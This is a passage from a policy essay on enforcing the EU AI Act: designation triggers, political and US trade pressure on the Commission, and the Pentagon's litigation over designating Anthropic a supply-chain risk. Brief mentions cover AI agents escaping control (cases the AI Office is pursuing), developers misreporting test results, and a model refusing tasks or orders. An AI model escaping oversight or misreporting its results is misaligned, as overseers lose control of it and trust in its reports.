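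Virkkunen has not played down the problem either. At a summit in Dublin in October, she said companies were not investing enough time and resources in testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. An authority trying to avoid a dispute would be unlikely to say this to reporters while its questions were still open.

However, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were also gathering evidence, and they could have cited 31 warnings as proof of activity. Requests for information are the least demanding step available to the AI Office, because they require a company to explain itself but not to change anything. If the office keeps responding to incomplete answers with more questions, it can go years without deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell.

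The office's position also resembles that of the lenient state examiners. It is supposed to help providers comply as well as police them, and Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important task was to speed up the creation of Europe's own foundation models. That aim could affect how officials judge a doubtful case about a European developer, even if they act in good faith.

Boot and Thakor's argument applies too. The office has held compliance talks with the leading companies since 2025, so a finding that one of them had been unsafe all along would raise questions about what the talks achieved. The panel may not be fully independent of that work either. Alessandro Abate, whom the Commission appointed as the office's lead scientific adviser in July, still appears on the Commission's November list of panel members. He may well be fair-minded, but he would be in an awkward position if he had to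 vote on an alert about a danger that the office had overlooked while he was advising it.

Whether an unused power reflects preparation or inaction depends on the power. In the cases about escaped agents, the office has kept escalating and is still collecting evidence, so four months without a penalty is preparation. That will be hard to defend if, by August 2027, the office has neither tested a model itself nor closed or escalated those cases. For comparison, the Commission completed the whole iPadOS case in less than eight months.

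The lack of a public list of models with systemic risk is harder to excuse. Publishing the list is a duty, and for models above the compute threshold the office needs only the notifications that providers already have to send. Confidentiality might justify leaving out some details, but probably not a model's name.

Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has had grounds to designate a model below the threshold and chosen not to, because it hasn't said whether it has examined any such model.

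### A trigger for the AI Act

A rule modelled on prompt corrective action could remove that uncertainty without making designation automatic. If a model scored above a published capability cut-off, or the panel adopted a qualified alert, the Commission would have 90 days to designate the model or record its reasons for not doing so. This would go further than a duty to explain, because the Commission would break the law if it did neither by the deadline.

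EU institutions and member states could enforce such a deadline by suing the Commission for failing to act, after first calling on it to act and giving it two months to respond. Such a case has almost no chance while the Act says only that the Commission "may" designate a model, but it would be much stronger if the Act set a date. A provider's competitors and users would still have no such right, so enforcement would depend on a government or the European Parliament being willing to sue.

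Only the legislature can change "may" to "shall". The Commission could partly bind itself by publishing guidelines that commit it to the same timetable, since the EU courts expect it to follow its own guidelines or give reasons for departing from them. But it could withdraw those guidelines when they became inconvenient, as the US council did with its guidance.

The American experience gives reasons to choose the trigger carefully. Compute gives earlier warning than bank capital, because a developer knows the figure before training begins, while a bank's capital falls only after the losses. But developers can stay under a compute threshold, and a capability test gives late warning if nobody runs it until months after release. A developer that controls its own test results may also be tempted to misreport them, as a bank may be when it values its own loans. An expert alert is harder to game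 because the 31 experts can consider evidence that no formula includes, but it depends on their finding time to vote.

Triggers also take up staff time. A deadline that covered hundreds of models would force 145 people to write reasons for not designating harmless ones, and they might miss a dangerous model as a result. Limiting the duty to alerts and to models near the frontier would keep the number of cases manageable.

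The loss reviews may be the easier part to copy. If a model outside the stricter category contributed to a serious incident, an independent body would have to report when the AI Office first had evidence about the model and what the office did with that evidence. The European Court of Auditors has examined the ECB's use of its powers over banks, so it could do this job with technical help. Officials who expected such a report could no longer count on problems staying hidden, which would weaken the incentive that Boot and Thakor described. The review would come too late to prevent the first incident, and it could work only if the office kept a record of the models it had considered but not designated.

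## Political and trade pressure, and how decisions can be shielded from it

Supervisors who put off closing failed banks often had their own reasons to wait. A government can also press an authority to leave a company alone or to single one out. In 2025 and 2026, the European Commission faced American threats over its treatment of US technology firms. In the winter of 2025–26, the US Defense Department moved to exclude the AI developer Anthropic as a security risk after a contract dispute.

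### American threats over EU digital rules

The Commission's first fines under the Digital Markets Act, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, according to Radio Svoboda's *Трамп пригрозил ЕС новыми пошлинами после миллиардного штрафа Google*. Each large penalty since then has brought a sharper response from Washington:

| Date | EU decision | US response | What the Commission did next |
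|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fined Apple and Meta | The White House called the fines extortion | Agreed a trade deal with the US that summer |
| September 2025 | Fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law | President Trump threatened a trade investigation | Opened the cases on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November |
| December 2025 | Fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act | The State Department barred five Europeans from the US, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton | Opened another investigation of X in January |
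| July 2026 | Fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act | Trump threatened new tariffs and an investigation | Sent the first formal requests under the AI Act in August |

Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026) reports that the Commission's latest fine on Google included €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its Play Store. The day after the decision, Trump promised an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which lets the US impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers discriminatory.

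Mason reported in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump also expected the EU to reverse the penalties entirely. A new investigation would take months, but he could revive a dormant one into European digital services taxes. The threat unsettled the 2025 trade deal, which capped US tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. Google said it appreciated the administration's engagement.

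The Commission kept acting against American firms. On 31 August, 38 days after the threat, it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, and in November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions under the AI Act. But its decision on the Amazon and Microsoft cloud services was still overdue in early December.

Timing alone is poor evidence that the cloud delay was a concession. On the day of the Google fine, for example, the US announced tariffs of at least 10% on the EU and about 60 other trading partners. The US had justified these as a measure against forced labour, and they mostly replaced temporary tariffs that were about to expire, so the shared date does not show that they were retaliation.

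The same caution applies to the Commission. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the Commission is giving way to pressure on the cloud cases. If it is, a missed date is 90% likely. If it isn't, a missed date is perhaps 60% likely, because the Commission had already been late with its preliminary findings. The delay should raise the observer's estimate only from 30% to about 39%.

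Pressure could also affect the size of a penalty, and that effect is even harder to detect. The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row* cites an EU official who put the Google fine at 0.22% of the company's annual revenue. The law allows up to 10%. The Commission may have been cautious because of the tariffs, or it may have thought a small fine proportionate for a first offence.

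In early September 2025, Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected to a planned fine on Google's advertising business while the EU was waiting for the US to cut tariffs on European cars. The European Commission imposed the fine within days. If the report was right, trade policy briefly delayed an enforcement decision but did not stop it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

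The Commission faced pressure to hold back, whereas in the Anthropic case political leaders announced a designation before their officials had written the reasons for it. The best account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the government's records.

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for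 autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

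Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The department's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

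The government had reasons worth considering. According to the memorandum, Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and models can drift as developers add new data. It also says Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations and had questioned Claude's use in one of them. An army has good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order in combat.

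Some of these reasons weakened in court. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of the company as the main difference between Claude and other models.

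Anthropic claimed that the designation was retaliation for its public criticism, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin agreed. The memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin also found that the department had never explained why milder measures would not work, although the law required it to.

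### Two courts, two statutes

The Department of War had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges to a designation under the second go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend that designation (*Order*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in military procurement during a conflict.

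On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the wording of the two laws helped produce opposite results:

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
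| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The DC Circuit majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals. One of them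 involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against saboteurs who work by deception, and that the ruling would let the department treat any contractor who insisted on its own terms as a security threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of the technology companies the trade association represents. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the piece quotes both sides of the ruling at length.

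The judges' politics don't fully explain the split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but President George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the broadest measures. Concern about Claude's reliability in combat can't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should stop using Claude for its accounts. The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower exclusion, from the department's own systems and its contractors' defence work, which is closer to a customer's ordinary choice of supplier. But the same officials took both steps within days of each other, and they announced the result before anyone wrote the risk assessment.

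On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

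Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe. Designation under the AI Act adds safety duties but doesn't stop anyone from buying the model. Its criteria also concern the model and its users, so a developer's opinions are irrelevant. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" shows how broadly a court can interpret a word, and an official who wanted to punish a developer could probably find something in Annex XIII to justify a designation.

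### Where pressure can reach an AI Act designation

The AI Office is part of a Commission department that answers to Henna Virkkunen. The Commission's 27 members normally take decisions together, after other departments have commented on the draft. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But the Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so its own trade officials can object to a draft as part of ordinary consultation.

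Pressure can affect a case before the final vote. Officials can close an alert without giving reasons, send a provider another round of questions, or accept a company's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. None of these steps has to become public, so a foreign government could get what it wanted without the Commission ever refusing to designate a model.

American pressure may focus mainly on other parts of the Act. The largest American developers' models already exceed the compute threshold, so Washington has more to gain from exemptions, low fines and slow investigations. Models that need a decision under Annex XIII are more likely to come from Chinese open-weight developers, smaller companies or European firms.

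For those firms the pressure may come from inside the EU. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models behind many AI products, which the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were also lobbying against. Governments that want a national champion have an interest in keeping its model out of the category and a foreign rival's model in it. Protecting decisions only from US pressure would therefore miss some of the likeliest cases.

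### Comparing the shields

The usual protections work differently depending on which way the pressure runs:

| Shield | Against pressure not to designate | Against pressure to designate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Voters have less control |
| Long fixed terms | Some | Some | Poor officials are hard to remove |
| Supermajority for designation | Harmful | Strong | More missed designations |
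| Published criteria and reasons | Some | Strong | Time to write them; firms can plan around them |
| Expert finding before the political decision | Some | Strong | A few weeks; experts become targets |
| Deadlines | Strong against delay | Weak | Rushed decisions |
| Court action for failure to act | Weak | None | A year or more |

The best evidence on legal independence comes from banking. In *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?*, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) scored the independence of bank regulators and supervisors in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019. After reforms that increased independence, banks had a smaller share of non-performing loans (loans not being repaid on time). They found no sign that banks became less efficient or less profitable.

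Stricter supervisors tend to make banks admit to more bad loans, as the comparison of federal and state examiners in the US showed. If reported bad loans fall after supervisors become more independent, the reason is therefore unlikely to be that banks are hiding more of them. But governments often reform supervision after a banking crisis, when bad loans would fall anyway, so some of the improvement may be coincidence. The index measures independence in law, and legally independent officials may still follow a government's lead, as members of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council seem to have done when it reversed its guidance.

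Independence also gives voters less control over decisions. An independent office that became too close to the companies it supervised would be harder for a new government to correct. To be independent, an office needs its own budget, because a ministry that controls its staffing can slow its work without giving it any instructions.

Fixed terms protect officials only if someone enforces them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the US Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, and the dispute over his power to do so went to the Supreme Court. The European Central Bank's six executive board members have stronger protection. They serve non-renewable eight-year terms, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early.

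The head of the AI Office has no comparable protection, since the Commission can move its senior officials to other posts. A single term of about five years would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on renewal. Members of the scientific panel, who serve two-year terms, face the same temptation. But a poor choice would stay for the full five years, in a field where expertise dates quickly.

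A supermajority requirement protects companies from politically motivated designations, but it also makes designations easier to block. The Commission can currently designate a model with 14 of its 27 votes, so opponents must keep 14 members from supporting it. If the rule required 18 votes, they would need to keep only 10 from doing so. On the US council, the Treasury Secretary can block a designation alone.

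Under rules in place since 2011, some fines on euro-area countries that break the EU's budget rules take effect unless national governments vote them down by a large majority. The first real test came in 2016, with Spain and Portugal. The Commission, which had to propose the fines, recommended cancelling them, and the governments agreed. The pressure had moved from the vote to the Commission's proposal. A similar voting rule would help with AI models only if the body proposing a designation were also protected from pressure.

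Published criteria and reasons let a court check a decision. In California, Judge Lin could compare the department's reasons with the law's requirements and with the department's own earlier conduct, and the mismatch was a large part of her finding of pretext. In Washington, the criteria were broad enough to fit the decision, and the department won. Precise criteria are therefore more useful than long explanations, but they take months to draft and need frequent revision.

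Publication does less to counter pressure not to designate a model, because there may be no decision to explain. The Commission could partly address this by requiring officials to record in the file any contact from a government, a company or another Commission department about a pending model. The provider and the scientific panel could see these notes, with trade secrets removed. Each note would take officials a few minutes. Some contacts would move to informal channels, but an official who left one out of the file would be breaking a rule.

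The Pentagon's rules separated expert findings from political decisions by requiring a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the contract talks. Instead, the department used an assessment from the negotiator, saying that a reorganisation had given his office the job. Judge Lin could treat this as a breach only because the rule named a particular official. The AI Act has no comparable rule for designating models.

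European medicines law takes a better approach. A scientific committee at the European Medicines Agency gives an opinion on each new drug, and the Commission then has 67 days to decide. The Commission rarely departs from the opinion, and must explain why in detail when it does. The panel could similarly give an opinion within about three weeks on whether an AI model meets the criteria, and the Commission would then decide whether to designate it.

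The experts would become more exposed to pressure. The American visa bans of December 2025 targeted individuals, and two of the panel's members are US nationals. Experts who travel to American conferences or work with American laboratories could lose the ability to do so. The panel could publish its opinions without recording how each member voted, but this would hide who disagreed unless the dissenters chose to sign their names.

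Deadlines matter most when a government wants a decision postponed until after a summit or a trade deal. In EU merger control they are binding. Once the Commission opens an in-depth investigation, it normally has 90 working days to decide, and the merger goes ahead if it misses the deadline. In February 2019 the Commission blocked the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom within its deadline, although the German and French governments had campaigned openly for the deal. One case can't prove that the deadline changed the outcome, but the deadline did prevent the Commission from waiting until the governments lost interest.

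The consequence of missing a deadline is as important as its length. If an AI model were cleared whenever the Commission missed the deadline, a government could prevent designation just by causing a delay. Designating by default would instead lead an overworked office to designate harmless models. A mandatory trigger that requires the Commission to designate or give written reasons avoids both results, though officials under time pressure may write poor reasons. A deadline also does nothing against pressure to designate, because officials can act quickly, as the Pentagon did when it finished its paperwork in two business days.

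Courts can act quickly when a company asks them to stop something. Anthropic won a temporary order in California 17 days after it sued, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to reach its final ruling. A lawsuit over a failure to designate a model would be slower and achieve less. The EU's General Court often takes well over a year, by which time the model might be obsolete, and its judgment would only oblige the Commission to take a decision. A member state that feared tariffs on its own exports would also be reluctant to sue.

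It is easier to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Any EU resident can do so for free. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to designate a model, but can ask to see the file and can publish a finding.

### An independent authority or answerable politicians

In its June 2023 position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed that the AI Office be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final law left the office inside the Commission, so creating such a body now would require new legislation.

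Setting up an AI authority could take many years. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in 2021, legislators approved it in 2024, and it will begin to supervise financial firms directly in 2028. An AI authority on the same timetable would start work in the early 2030s. Meanwhile, the AI Office might lose staff to the new body and leave difficult cases for it.

EU law also limits what such an authority could do. In its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that EU institutions may not give outside bodies wide discretionary powers. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban some financial trades because the law defined that power precisely. Designation under Annex XIII looks more like wide discretion, so the law would need to set precise criteria before such an authority could designate models.

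The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, has a procedure that could also limit political pressure on AI designations. The Board adopts a plan for a failing bank, which takes effect unless the Commission or the national governments object within 24 hours. In June 2017 it used this procedure to sell the Spanish bank Banco Popular overnight. An AI authority could likewise adopt a designation that took effect after 30 days unless the Commission objected and published its reasons, so politicians could still block it, but only openly.

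There is a serious argument for letting commissioners keep their discretion over designation. EU countries exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, one extra percentage point of tariff would cost about €5.3 billion a year, nearly six times the Google fine. European exporters and American buyers would share that cost, and many of the workers affected would have nothing to do with AI. An independent expert has no mandate to decide whether designating one model is worth that risk, while a commissioner at least has to defend the choice before the European Parliament.

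Each concession encourages further threats, just as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect it with dams. Committing to decide on published criteria helps partly because it gives the Commission a reason to refuse that isn't personal or political.

Whether a model matches the most advanced ones is a factual question, and trade has no bearing on it. How strictly to enforce the resulting duties, and when, is partly a political choice that elected governments may reasonably want to influence. If the Commission exempts a model to secure a trade deal, it should have to record that the model met the criteria and that trade was the reason for the exemption. The provider's rivals and the Parliament could then judge whether the deal justified the exemption.

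The Parliament can question a commissioner, but it can dismiss only the whole Commission, by a two-thirds majority, and it has never done so. No parliament would dismiss the Commission over one AI model. For decisions of this size, politicians are held accountable mainly by members, journalists and courts, who can ask very few questions if the file contains no decision.
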